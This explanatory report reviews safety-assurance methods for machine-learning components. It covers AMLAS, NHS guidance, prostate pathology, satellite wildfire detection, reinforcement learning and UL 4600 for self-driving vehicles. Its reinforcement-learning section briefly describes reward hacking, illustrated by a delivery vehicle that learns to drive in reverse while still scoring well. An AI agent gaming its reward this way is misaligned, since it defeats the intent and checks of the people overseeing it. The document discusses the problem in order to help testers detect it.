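| Less dense tissue | 900 | 855 | 95% |
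| Very dense tissue | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All women | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

If the company's target is 90%, the software passes. Yet half of the 90 missed cancers are in a tenth of the women.

Suppose the company had started from the screening programme. The software replaces one of two human readers, and the programme recalls a woman if either reader sees something suspicious. The programme decides that both readers may miss at most 5% of cancers in any density group. If the remaining human reader misses 20% of the cancers in very dense tissue, the software may miss at most 25% of them, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The ML safety requirement is therefore a sensitivity of at least 75% in this group. The software fails this requirement because it misses 45% of the cancers, which means that 9% get past both readers.

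Even this calculation is too optimistic if the software and the human tend to miss the same faint tumours, because it treats their errors as independent. The company also needs enough cases to test the requirement. If the test set had only 20 cancers in very dense tissue and the software found 17, its measured sensitivity would be 85%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 97%, so the company could not tell whether the software met the 75% requirement.

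### What NHS Digital added to AMLAS

Laher and colleagues also found gaps in AMLAS. It did not set out the role of clinicians or divide duties between manufacturer and hospital. It had no explicit check for fairness, did not adequately address data drift (a change over time in the patients or images the model is used on), and gave no guidance for the period after deployment. The project team concluded that healthcare needed only supplementary guidance, not a separate method.

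That guidance is NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which manufacturers are supposed to read alongside AMLAS. NHS Digital, then the national IT body for health and care in England, last edited it in February 2023.

| AMLAS stage | Main additions for healthcare |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Look for hazards in people's behaviour and information flows as well as technology; have clinicians help describe the clinical pathway; define the intended use |
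| 2. Requirements | Have clinicians help write them; consider properties such as explainability; add a requirement on data drift |
| 3. Data | Look for bias when checking relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance; have clinicians appraise the data |
| 4. Learning | State the intended use and limits of the finished model |
| 5. Verification | No specific addition |
| 6. Deployment | Involve clinicians in integration tests and scenarios; divide duties with the hospital; agree how to monitor and change the model |

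NHS Digital states that high performance is not the same as safe performance, and gives the example of rare conditions. A model may do very well on typical cases, but if the data contain few examples of a rare variant, the overall performance figure is little evidence of whether the model can recognise it. Manufacturers have to justify each metric in terms of patient safety, including the balance between missed disease and false alarms, and will usually need several metrics.

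On fairness, NHS Digital warns manufacturers not to assume that past records are unbiased just because they come from the target hospital. Those records reflect changes in equipment, procedures, staff and patient populations, each of which can introduce a bias that the model learns.

NHS Digital lists six points where clinicians have a defined role, in stages 1, 2, 3 and 6. The list leaves out stage 4, where developers choose between a model that misses less disease and one that raises fewer false alarms. Radiologists could contribute a lot to that choice, and firms could still involve them, since NHS Digital says the list is not prescriptive.

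NHS Digital adds topics missing from AMLAS but leaves manufacturers to work out most of the detail. It covers deployment briefly, advising that the manufacturer and hospital should agree who monitors the model, who approves changes and what happens if performance drops. If a manufacturer claims it can integrate and monitor the software without the hospital, NHS Digital recommends asking for clear evidence. For data drift, the manufacturer writes a requirement in stage 2 and shows in stage 6 that the product meets it, but NHS Digital gives no method for measuring drift and no limit on how much is acceptable.

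### Prostate biopsies in an NHS hospital

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) covers a hospital's side of this work. It studies the Paige Prostate Suite, a commercial product that helps pathologists look for cancer in prostate tissue, during a trial at three NHS sites, and draws mainly on one of them. The team came from York, Oxford and Paige itself, so it had access to the manufacturer's records but was not independent of the manufacturer.

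Jia and colleagues call their result a deployment safety case. It covers the use, in one place, of a finished model whose settings the hospital cannot adjust. AMLAS's developers have counted this work as an application of their method, but "deployment safety case" is the better description. Jia and colleagues cite AMLAS only as related work on assurance during development, and they neither follow its six stages nor fill in its argument patterns.

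They began by mapping the clinical workflow:

1. Clinicians take several samples from the prostate. The laboratory slices and stains them and scans the slides.
2. Paige's detection module labels each scanned slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide it marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer, and adds a tissue map that fogs out everything that looks harmless.
3. A grading module estimates the Gleason score of the suspicious slides. This score describes how abnormal the tissue looks and in practice runs from 6, the lowest grade of cancer, to 10.
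4. The pathologist examines the slides, can click a button to reveal the software's output, and makes the diagnosis.

The detection module learned from the diagnosis for each slide, without anyone outlining the tumours. This saves a great deal of labelling, but without those outlines the module can correctly identify a slide as containing cancer and still point to the wrong spot.

### Eight hazards

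A team with clinical, ML and safety backgrounds used SHARD, a technique for computer-based systems, to find hazards. In SHARD, analysts ask what would happen if each flow of information were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. A missing warning became H1, an unwanted warning H2 and a late result H8. "Early" did not apply. "Incorrect" produced the other five hazards, in which the software correctly labels the slide as suspicious but gets something else wrong.

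| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Change from the manufacturer's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | New control, same overall risk |
| H2: reports cancer on a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | New control, same overall risk |
| H3: marks a benign spot | Low | Negligible | Minor | New control, lower risk |
| H4: tissue map leaves out some of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
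| H5: tissue map includes benign areas | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More precise definition |
| H6: tissue map shows only benign areas | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| H7: Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More precise definition |
| H8: result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

The ratings depend on the clinical setting. The team rated the severity of H8, missing output, as negligible because the pathologist can work without the software, though a programmer might consider it a serious failure. An error on a single slide need not harm the patient, because the hospital takes several samples and cuts each at three levels, spread over two slides. Cancer that the software misses on one slide may show up on another.

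The team wrote "differs" instead of "wrong" in H7 because pathologists disagree about Gleason scores. In one example, the software gave a slide a score of 8, while the pathologist gave it a 7 because most of the glands were still well formed. On another patient's slide, the software marked a benign spot as the most suspicious instead of the 0.6 mm of real cancer, although the tissue map did show the cancer, along with some benign areas. In a third case, the software reported cancer on a benign slide from a man who had cancer in another sample. These examples confirm that the hazards occur in practice. However, none is a missed cancer and all three men had cancer, so they are weak evidence of how often an error would change a patient's diagnosis.

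No hazard reached the highest rating, major, which would have made further mitigation compulsory, but this result depends on a few judgements. In the team's matrix, a hazard of significant severity (death or permanent harm) is a major risk if its probability is medium or higher. H1, missed cancers, would have been major if the team had judged its probability to be medium instead of low. They had no operational data from which to calculate a frequency, and they describe the analysis as primarily qualitative.

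H7 would also be major if its severity were rated one step higher. Jia and colleagues accept that a wrong Gleason score could lead to too much or too little treatment, but they rate the severity as moderate for two reasons. One is that doctors also consider blood tests, cancer stage and other findings before choosing a treatment, which is reasonable. The other is that the software only grades slides it has already flagged. That explains why a missed cancer belongs under H1, but a wrong grade on a flagged slide can still do harm.

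Standard metrics can also mislead when applied to Gleason scores. Developers often report weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of grades and usually penalises larger disagreements more. Confusing pattern 3 with pattern 4 may harm patients more than confusing 4 with 5, yet each is a disagreement of one step. Jia and colleagues want developers to adjust such metrics to the clinical risk and give their reasons in the safety case, a derivation that manufacturers A and B had skipped.

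### Removing patients' identities

The hazard that belonged most clearly to the hospital was that results could be matched to the wrong patients, and it came from a privacy rule. The hospital did not want the Paige software to have direct access to patients' identities, and it wanted pathologists to keep working in its laboratory information system. That system therefore selects the relevant slides automatically and removes identifying details before the images go to Paige. The hospital then has to match the returned results to the right patients.

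If that goes wrong, even a correct analysis can be dangerous. Suppose two men's results are swapped and only one of them has cancer. The pathologist then sees a clear result for the man with cancer and a warning for the man without it. Both analyses are correct, so no accuracy test of the model would find the problem. The hazard table lists this mismatch as a possible cause of both H1 and H2.

The hospital's IT specialists built a control that the paper calls contextual launch. The laboratory system generates a unique link for each patient, and the pathologist opens the results through that link instead of looking for the patient in a separate program. The team left the overall ratings for H1 and H2 unchanged because it judged that the new link controlled the risk added by removing the identities.

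The other sites may need different controls, because each connected the software differently. One linked it directly to the laboratory system, another linked it to a specimen-tracking system, and another exported images daily and uploaded them to the cloud. Pathologists who have to move between separate screens have more opportunities to match a slide with the wrong patient. A manufacturer could foresee mismatches in general, but it could hardly analyse every hospital's connections before selling the product.

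### How much was new

Jia and colleagues compared their eight hazards with the log that Paige compiled during development. The log included a general hazard of false quantification or grading, which the team split into H4 to H7. H4 to H6 concern the tissue map, which is in the version approved for Britain and Europe but not the one approved by the US regulator. H7 arises because the hospital uses the detection and grading modules together.

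The tissue map also lowered the risk of H3. In an earlier study without the map, one pathologist correctly identified cancer but changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing that the spot marked by the software was benign. With the map, a pathologist can see every suspicious area. However, the map introduced three new possible errors, which the team rated as less severe than a missed cancer.

The comparison does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the analysis found new hazards that developers cannot identify during development. Paige could have analysed the tissue map before any hospital installed it, and four of the hazards reported as new are more precise versions of one it had already recorded. The mismatch caused by the hospital's privacy rule is much better evidence for analysing each site separately.

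### A safety case that still needs its evidence

The team then arranged the analysis as a GSN diagram. The top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software. Four claims sit below it, about missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect output and late results. The claims below those are that particular controls deal with particular causes, for example that contextual launch deals with the mismatch between results and patients.

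Every claim at the bottom of the diagram is marked "to be developed". The evidence is supposed to come from the wider evaluation of the software and from the hospital's clinical safety team. The published version therefore shows which evidence the hospital needs but does not yet include it. For example, pathologists receive training on the software's typical errors, but there is no evidence yet on whether the training works. The SMIRK team published test results to support its claims, but only from a simulator.

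Jia and colleagues' safety case identifies hazards and controls but sets no numerical requirement that would let the hospital decide when the software has become too unreliable. Laher and colleagues found the opposite weakness in manufacturers A and B, which had performance figures but had not derived them from system hazards. AMLAS could connect hazards to performance figures if the manufacturer used the hospital's hazards to set requirements for the model.

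### The pathologist as a safety control

Much of the Paige argument depends on the pathologist, who makes the final decision and is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The software hides its output until the pathologist clicks a button, which encourages an independent look at the slide. But a pathologist who has seen the software get hundreds of slides right may start to check less carefully. Jia and colleagues recognise this risk but did not measure it. They suggest regular audits that compare the software's output with the pathologist's diagnosis and record the reasons for disagreements.

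Some evidence from another product suggests that the concern is realistic. The MHRA, the UK medicines and medical devices regulator, describes a trial of a monitoring dashboard at two hospital sites in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The trial covered 180 reports and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one site. Contributing factors included fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience level. This shows why a safety case needs evidence about its human controls, and that two hospitals can get different results, although the sample is small and the result does not show that pathologists rely too much on Paige.

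Professional guidance has begun to cover the period after deployment too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives NHS radiology and cancer departments step-by-step advice. Its case studies include a misdiagnosis in children and the effects of updating the software or the scanner. A hospital could use the results of this monitoring as evidence in a deployment safety case, even if the manufacturer had not followed AMLAS.

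Few hospitals seem to document safety as thoroughly as the Paige team did. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that, of 14,848 digital technologies in use at NHS trusts and regional health boards in England, 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. The figures cover digital products of every kind, so they don't measure imaging AI specifically, but they suggest that most hospitals probably wouldn't produce a detailed safety case just because a standard calls for one.

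NHS England is revising both standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and named AI governance among the missing topics. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. For now, health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the standards, but recent changes in the law allow future versions to be mandatory, including for IT suppliers.

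## AMLAS applied to satellites, driving perception and reinforcement learning

The prostate team left the evidence in its safety case to be filled in later. The safety case for a satellite wildfire detection system contains test results, although the system has not flown. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) call this safety case the first fully developed one for an ML component in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, but SMIRK's appeared a year earlier. Two of the four authors helped write AMLAS, and the other two worked at Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow. The safety case covers only the fire alerts, not the project's second component, which maps burnt land and is described in the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*.

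### A fire alarm in orbit

The design uses eight small satellites at an altitude of 450 kilometres. An onboard neural network marks the pixels that show fire, and the satellite sends the location to the ground as a short text. An image is 20.4 megabytes and an alert is 5 kilobytes, so sending 30 alerts takes about an eighth of a second, while sending 30 images would take eight minutes. FIRMS, NASA's existing fire service, takes around 51 hours to report a fire in the worst case.

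A safety assessment of the whole service found two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire or respond to one that does not exist. The team derived the network's requirements from these hazards.

| Requirement on the whole service | Requirement on the network | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m | Mark nothing 6 or more pixels outside the real fire | 6 pixels are 180 m |
| Alert the emergency services within 3 hours of the start | None | Orbits and radio links dominate the delay |
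| Identify 95% of the fires the satellite captures | Identify 95% of fires above a set intensity | FIRMS misses 5% |
| Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS | At most 52 a month | FIRMS average for the US |

This is easier to follow than SMIRK's borrowed thresholds, and easier to check for mistakes, because every figure can be traced to a hazard and to a service that fire crews already use. FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, of which about 52 are false. The team applied the same figure of 52 to Oregon, the only region in its safety case, although Oregon covers less than 3% of the country.

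The network's requirements also leave out some fires that the service has to report, because they cover only daytime fires of at least 30 by 30 metres that are hot enough to pass an accepted test for satellite images. A fire that starts at dusk is out of scope until morning, and every fire is out of scope while it is small, when a warning would help most. So the network affects whether the service meets the three-hour limit, even though the team assigned it no part of that requirement.

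There may also be gaps in ground coverage between frames. The satellite travels 35.7 kilometres in the five seconds between processed frames, but the longer side of a frame covers only 32.5 kilometres. A fire in a gap would not count as a miss on that pass, because the 95% figure applies only to fires the satellite captures.

### Failure over Tokyo

The developers trained the network on 2018 Landsat-8 satellite images of South America. Software had labelled the fires, and Hawkins and colleagues noted that it could mislabel intense heat in cities as fire. An early version of the network missed large areas of fire. The developers then divided the images into smaller tiles so that more fires in the training data were cut off at the edge of an image, as they would be in operation.

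On 1,000 labelled test tiles, the network missed eight fires and had no false positives. The lack of false positives is weak evidence, because the test counted one only if the network wrongly marked at least 24 of the 2,304 pixels in a tile without fire. Those 24 pixels cover about two hectares, while the smallest fires in scope fill a single pixel.

A team from another organisation collected the verification images. It chose New Zealand for rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairie for grassland. It also varied the size of the fires and the cloud cover. The network failed on every urban image, producing many false detections each time. It failed on only one other image, where the marked area did not line up with the fire, and the team had not yet found out why.

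The mislabelled city heat in the training data is a plausible cause of the urban failures. AMLAS helped because the robustness requirement listed land types, so someone had to find images of cities, and the results for cities were kept separate from the rest. Hawkins and colleagues recommend recording the failure as a limit on use. An operator could suppress alerts over cities, since a satellite's position is known, but would miss real fires at the cities' edges.

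For the deployment stage, the team ran the network on real images of Oregon in a simulation that included hardware. They had planned to compare the detections with those from FIRMS, but the two satellites had taken their images at quite different times, so FIRMS could not serve as ground truth. Instead, the team inspected the images by eye and counted the errors under three standards, which differ mainly in how they treat doubtful pixels.

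| Standard | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections, so it met the 95% requirement under all three standards. Its 96 false alerts were nearly twice the limit of 52, though the paper describes them as marginally over it. The limit is also for a month, while the count comes from simulated passes that may have shown unusually many fires, so the percentage of detections that are false is a fairer comparison. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false, compared with roughly 3% of the network's under the moderate standard and 10% under the critical one. Only the generous standard supports the claim that the new system is no worse than the old one.

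### A stop sign detector on paper

Paterson and colleagues, who all helped write AMLAS, take a stop sign detector through all six stages in their journal paper, but they call it an illustrative example. Besides meeting the 95% detection requirement, the detector has to keep false stop signs to fewer than 1% of frames and place real ones within 1.2 metres of their true position. At 30 frames a second, 1% would allow up to 18 false signs a minute, so the software that combines the frames has to remove nearly all of them.

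The data stage is the most realistic part. The images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. Signs warning of particular animals are rare, so the team merges them into one class. Speed-limit signs are too common, so the team drops some. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

Verification combines tests with a mathematical proof of robustness to fog. For each verification image, a tool calculates how much simulated fog the network can tolerate before its answer might change. In the example, performance falls below the requirement once the fog level passes 0.5, and the team would have to argue that the car will not normally encounter thicker fog. The proof covers only the images in the verification set and fog that behaves like the simulated fog.

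At the deployment stage, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights less precisely. Tests on the developers' own computers would not reveal the effect of this change, so the team has to repeat its verification on the car's hardware. The example is useful as instruction, but the fog curve is illustrative and the paper reports no measured results for a finished detector, so it cannot show whether a real detector would have passed.

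### What users taught the authors of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues also discuss lessons from earlier applications. The team behind the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, found the first two stages a significant challenge. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe, and then on how the model's recommendations could contribute to them. They also take from SMIRK the importance of context and of repeating the stages.

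The authors consider the link from system hazards to model requirements a strength of AMLAS. The weakness they describe is mainly in ML practice, where developers ask whether the technology is safe and pay too little attention to the system around it. They list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify data requirements on safety grounds, and how to check that requirements and evidence remain valid during use.

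These are the authors' own readings of a few published cases, and York staff took part in most of them. The wildfire paper mentions more than 1,000 downloads of the guidance, but downloads don't show how many safety cases were finished. York researchers also wrote some of the follow-up work on cars. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, addresses requirements for a car's perception component. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies a car industry specification for AI safety.

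### Trains and aircraft

Railways have had little opportunity to use such methods on a working product. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that strict standards and regulations still keep AI out of safety-critical applications.

The safe.trAIn research project has nevertheless worked towards a safety case for a driverless regional train. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) introduces a method similar to AMLAS and illustrates it with the train's track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show track. The method starts from a list of known weaknesses of AI. For each weakness, the developers set goals, turn them into requirements they can verify, and collect evidence that the weakness is absent. The illustration is partial, covering one component and three weaknesses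 from the list: inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness.

In aviation, the closest work comes from outside the AMLAS team and concerns single steps of AMLAS. Pai's calculation for airfield signs belongs to the requirements stage. Ewen Denney and Pai worked on the period after deployment, for uncrewed aircraft that taxi with the help of neural networks. According to Paterson and colleagues, Denney and Pai derived indicators to monitor during operation and defined how the system should recover when something goes wrong. AMLAS includes this kind of monitoring in its last stage but leaves the method to the team applying it.

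### Reinforcement learning

All the AMLAS activities on data assume that a team can collect a data set, check it and then train on it. In reinforcement learning there may be no such set. Instead, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. The agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, so a bad policy also produces an unbalanced set of experiences.

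In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS and call the result AMLAS-RL. All five are at York, and one of them, Hawkins, co-wrote AMLAS.

| Stage | What changes in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | They concern sequences of actions and may be the same as those on the whole system |
| 3. Data | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets |
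| 4. Learning | The development log must include the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Independent testers follow the verification plan and look beyond the reward |
| 6. Deployment | The error log records sequences of states |

Stage 3 changes the most. The four data properties still apply, but when the agent trains in a simulator, they describe how it gets its experience. Accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real physics, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment. Relevance means that the simulated sensor readings resemble the real ones. Balance requires a training plan that makes the agent explore widely and also return to some situations.

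The reward function needs separate scrutiny because of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load. Its reward would still be high, so testers need other measures to detect such behaviour.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle, not an industrial product. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, stay out of eight unsafe zones as far as possible and avoid one obstacle. The developers trained it and tested it in 1,000 random trials. The verification plan then included 500 more random trials and 250 in which the vehicle starts close to the obstacle.

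| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle, so the team recommends going back to stage 3. These failures are a good argument for a separate verification plan, since the developers had found no reason to stop in their own tests.

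The passing results are less certain than they look. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below the requirement. The bigger problem is that the tests report average steps in unsafe zones, while the limit applies to each mission. The limit is per mission because the team's hazard analysis found substantial risk to the cargo from about 20 steps onwards. Many missions could be well over 20 even with an average of 16.

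The testers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further trials and checked the requirements on that model. The paper's formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended formulas, so this is probably an error in the write-up, but a reviewer of a real safety case would need to catch it.

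A group outside the AMLAS team has applied part of the original method to reinforcement learning on a physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar research platform. Its first author, Mithila Sivakumar, studied at York University in Toronto, which is unrelated to the University of York. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) writes that gaps in the literature on safety cases hinder thorough assurance. According to Imrie and colleagues, the QCar team drew on AMLAS and SMIRK but used only three of the six stages, and only after the component had been built. The safety case could therefore document the component but not influence its training. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their own example with a physical robot that learns in simulation first, which would test whether evidence from a simulator still holds in the physical world.

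## UL 4600 in the self-driving vehicle industry

Test results have been published for the wildfire detector and the simulated delivery vehicle, but neither is in service. Autonomous trucks already share the road with human drivers in nearly 40 US states, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600. But the trucks' developers have published far less about their neural networks than the SMIRK team did about its simulated brake.

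Several of these developers use UL 4600 or helped to write it. The standard covers the whole vehicle, so claims about a pedestrian detector make up only a small part of the safety case, alongside claims about sensors, maintenance and company culture.

### What the standard covers on machine learning

ISO 26262, the car industry's older standard on malfunctions, is poorly suited to perception software. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify everything a system is supposed to do, but nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian. Developers instead give the network labelled pictures of pedestrians, which serve as the specification. If the labellers skipped everyone in a wheelchair, the developers have in effect specified a detector that ignores wheelchair users.

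Under UL 4600, a team makes claims about perception and supports them with evidence, so it can do without a complete specification. UL includes these topics in the scope of the current edition, and each of them matters for a learned component:

- training, test and field data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or biased, which would include wrong labels
- simulation models that are imprecise or incomplete
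- defects in the tools and systems that collect and process data
- updates and upgrades to the vehicle
- changes in the outside world, such as new types of object on the road or new behaviour

The second topic would have been awkward for SMIRK, whose simulated radar gave every pedestrian the same signature.

The effects of an update are harder to trace in a neural network than in ordinary code. A programmer who edits a rule about braking on ice can usually tell which tests to repeat. If developers retrain an object detector on more pictures of children, weights change throughout the network, and its results for cyclists may change too. Wagner and Carlan (2024), of the safety firm Edge Case Research, point out in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that UL 4600 emphasises analysing how system changes affect the safety case. After retraining a network, a cautious developer would recheck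 every claim that relies on the old version's test results.

Once the vehicle is in service, the company tracks safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a limit, attached to a claim. If the measurement breaches the limit, the claim may be false. The cause may be a flaw in the training data, according to a presentation on UL 4600 by Fratrik and Nneji (2020), also of Edge Case. In that case, the company has to fix the data, retrain the model and deal with the vehicles already on the road.

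The four grades of prompt, from mandatory to recommended, separate what every safety case needs from what may help. The requirement on perception performance has a compulsory and an optional part. In the voting draft of December 2019, a team that claims acceptable performance has to support the claim with at least the false negative and false positive rates. It may add "other relevant metrics". (The first edition differs from this draft only in minor ways, according to the Internet Archive's page *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019*, but UL has since revised the requirements on sensors and object tracking.)

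UL also requires teams to consider every prompt, even one that seems irrelevant to their vehicle, and to argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". These statements are compatible if the team records why something doesn't matter. A company whose trucks only use motorways could leave out school crossings, but it would have to explain what happens when the police divert traffic through a town.

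### An answer for the pedestrian detector

A developer could answer the perception requirement with a single sentence stating that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and that 0.5% of its detections are false. This answer would include both compulsory numbers, but an assessor would learn very little from it.

The numbers depend on what counts as a miss. Test software pairs each detection with a real person, and developers use different rules for how close the two must be. One common rule accepts a detection whose centre is within two metres of the person's. SMIRK's testers instead required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least 50%.

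A pedestrian might occupy a square half a metre wide on the ground, and the detector might place a square of the same size 25 centimetres too far to the left. The two squares would share a third of their combined area. The 50% rule would count this as a missed pedestrian and a false detection, while the two-metre rule would count it as correct. But the two-metre rule would also accept a detection 1.8 metres off, which could place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are standing in front of the car.

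The rates also treat all errors alike. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* reports that several researchers object to this because some false positives are highly relevant to safety and others are harmless. A pedestrian falsely detected in a distant field changes nothing, but one falsely detected in the lane can cause a rear-end collision. One metric, the Planning Kullback-Leibler divergence, accounts for this by measuring how much the detector's errors change the path that the driving software is likely to choose. The entries in a well-known object detection contest would have finished in a significantly different order if ranked by this metric.

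A better answer would therefore start from what the car has to do. The example below uses invented figures for a car that drives itself in a city at up to 50 km/h.

| Part of the answer | Content for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects people in its path, or about to enter it, early enough to stop comfortably |
| Source of the distance | With half a second of delay and braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 39 metres from 50 km/h |
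| False negatives | At most 1 encounter in 10,000 without a steady detection by 40 metres |
| False positives | At most one hard stop for a non-existent person per 50,000 km |
| Other metrics | Position error; breaks in tracking; results by age, posture, clothing and light |
| Data | Where the pictures came from, who checked the labels, how the team kept test routes out of the training data |
| Changes | Which tests the team repeats after retraining |
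| Monitoring | An SPI for people whom the car first detects at less than 40 metres |

To be 95% confident that the true false negative rate is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent encounters with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss. To make the same claim about children at night, it would need 30,000 encounters with children at night, which nobody is likely to collect on real roads. The team could argue for a looser limit if the car also has a laser scanner (lidar) that finds people, but it would then need evidence that the camera and the lidar don't miss the same people.

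### Who checks the answer

UL 4600 provides for two checks, a self-assessment by the development team's own experts and an audit by an independent assessor. The second edition, in 2022, changed the name of the first check from self-audit to self-assessment. For the pedestrian detector, the team's experts would ask whether the car can brake at 3 m/s² on a wet street and whether one miss in 10,000 encounters is good enough. The independent assessor, who audits mainly for completeness and traceability, would check that each number in the table can be traced to a test report and that the team has addressed every prompt, and might notice that there are no results for wheelchair users.

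This leaves the hardest technical judgements to the people who have most to gain from a favourable answer. An outside assessor would give some protection, and Koopman encourages companies to hire one, such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register, instead of using an employee. Companies don't have to buy the assessment from UL, and the standards organisation is separate from the UL company that sells assessments.

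The public learns little from either check. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessment report states how far the developer conforms to the standard but leaves out the contents of the safety case. The developer does not have to show those contents to anyone outside the company or announce that it has passed. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

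### Uber's framework and the problem with conformance ratios

UL 4600 and Uber's Safety Case Framework both followed a crash in March 2018, when an Uber prototype hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The next month Michael Wagner, the chief executive of Edge Case, spoke at a UL event, and UL's Deborah Prince then approached him about a standard. Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, published its framework for anyone to use in July 2019, more than eight months before UL 4600 came out. Wagner and Carlan write that Uber was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, and that Edge Case independently reviewed the framework before its release.

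Uber did not claim that its framework conformed to UL 4600, but academic researchers compared the two in 2021 and expressed the result as conformance ratios. Like a maturity rubric, a ratio turns a long argument into something a manager can compare across companies. However, calculating one requires several debatable choices.

The first is what to count as a match. A framework is a tree of claims that still lacks most of its evidence. If it claims that the vehicle perceives other road users adequately, a lenient analyst could count the perception requirement as met, while a strict one would object that the framework gives no false negative rate, which the standard requires. The same framework could therefore get a high or a low ratio on this topic, depending on the analyst.

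A company may also spread one topic over several branches of its argument, or cover several requirements with one broad claim. A simple ratio gives every requirement the same weight, so leaving out black tyre marks on fresh asphalt would lower the ratio as much as leaving out pedestrians.

Even a carefully calculated ratio would mostly measure whether Uber's engineers had thought of the same topics as UL's panel. Some agreement was to be expected, because Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety, was among the panel's first members, and Edge Case, which reviewed the framework, also helped UL develop the standard. A high ratio would therefore be weak evidence that the framework was complete, and no evidence about how often an Uber car failed to detect people.

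### Edge Case's template for a safety case

Edge Case has since published its own framework. Its co-founder Koopman was the lead author of UL 4600, according to Ansys' *UL4600 Making the Case*, so the firm knows the standard about as well as anyone. It also earns money by helping companies apply the standard. Wagner and Carlan base the framework on years of work with self-driving vehicle developers and on assessments of defence systems.

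The framework is a template in GSN. At the top is the claim that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD, and three branches support it:

- "Live It Right": the organisations that build and run the vehicle manage safety well and have a sound safety culture.
- "Engineer It Right": the developers found the hazards, designed the vehicle to control them, and tested the result according to recognised standards.
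- "Operate It Right": the limits on the vehicle's use are in place, and events on the road match the predictions.

Limits on a vehicle's use can make up for weaknesses in its perception. For example, if there is little evidence that the vehicle detects children reliably, the company can keep it away from school zones.

Edge Case published the first nine levels of claims under this top claim, but not its templates for the underlying documents. Most of the published claims are about processes. Wagner and Carlan suggest that teams could use the AMLAS patterns to develop the argument at the lower levels, where the ML components are. A developer with only the public part of the framework would still have to construct the whole argument for the pedestrian detector.

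The reasoning behind the three branches is called positive trust balance. Serious crashes are too rare for anyone to prove before launch that a self-driving vehicle is safer than a human driver, although many people want that proof. Edge Case's alternative is to combine testing, good engineering, safety culture and feedback from the road, and to keep checking the safety prediction after launch.

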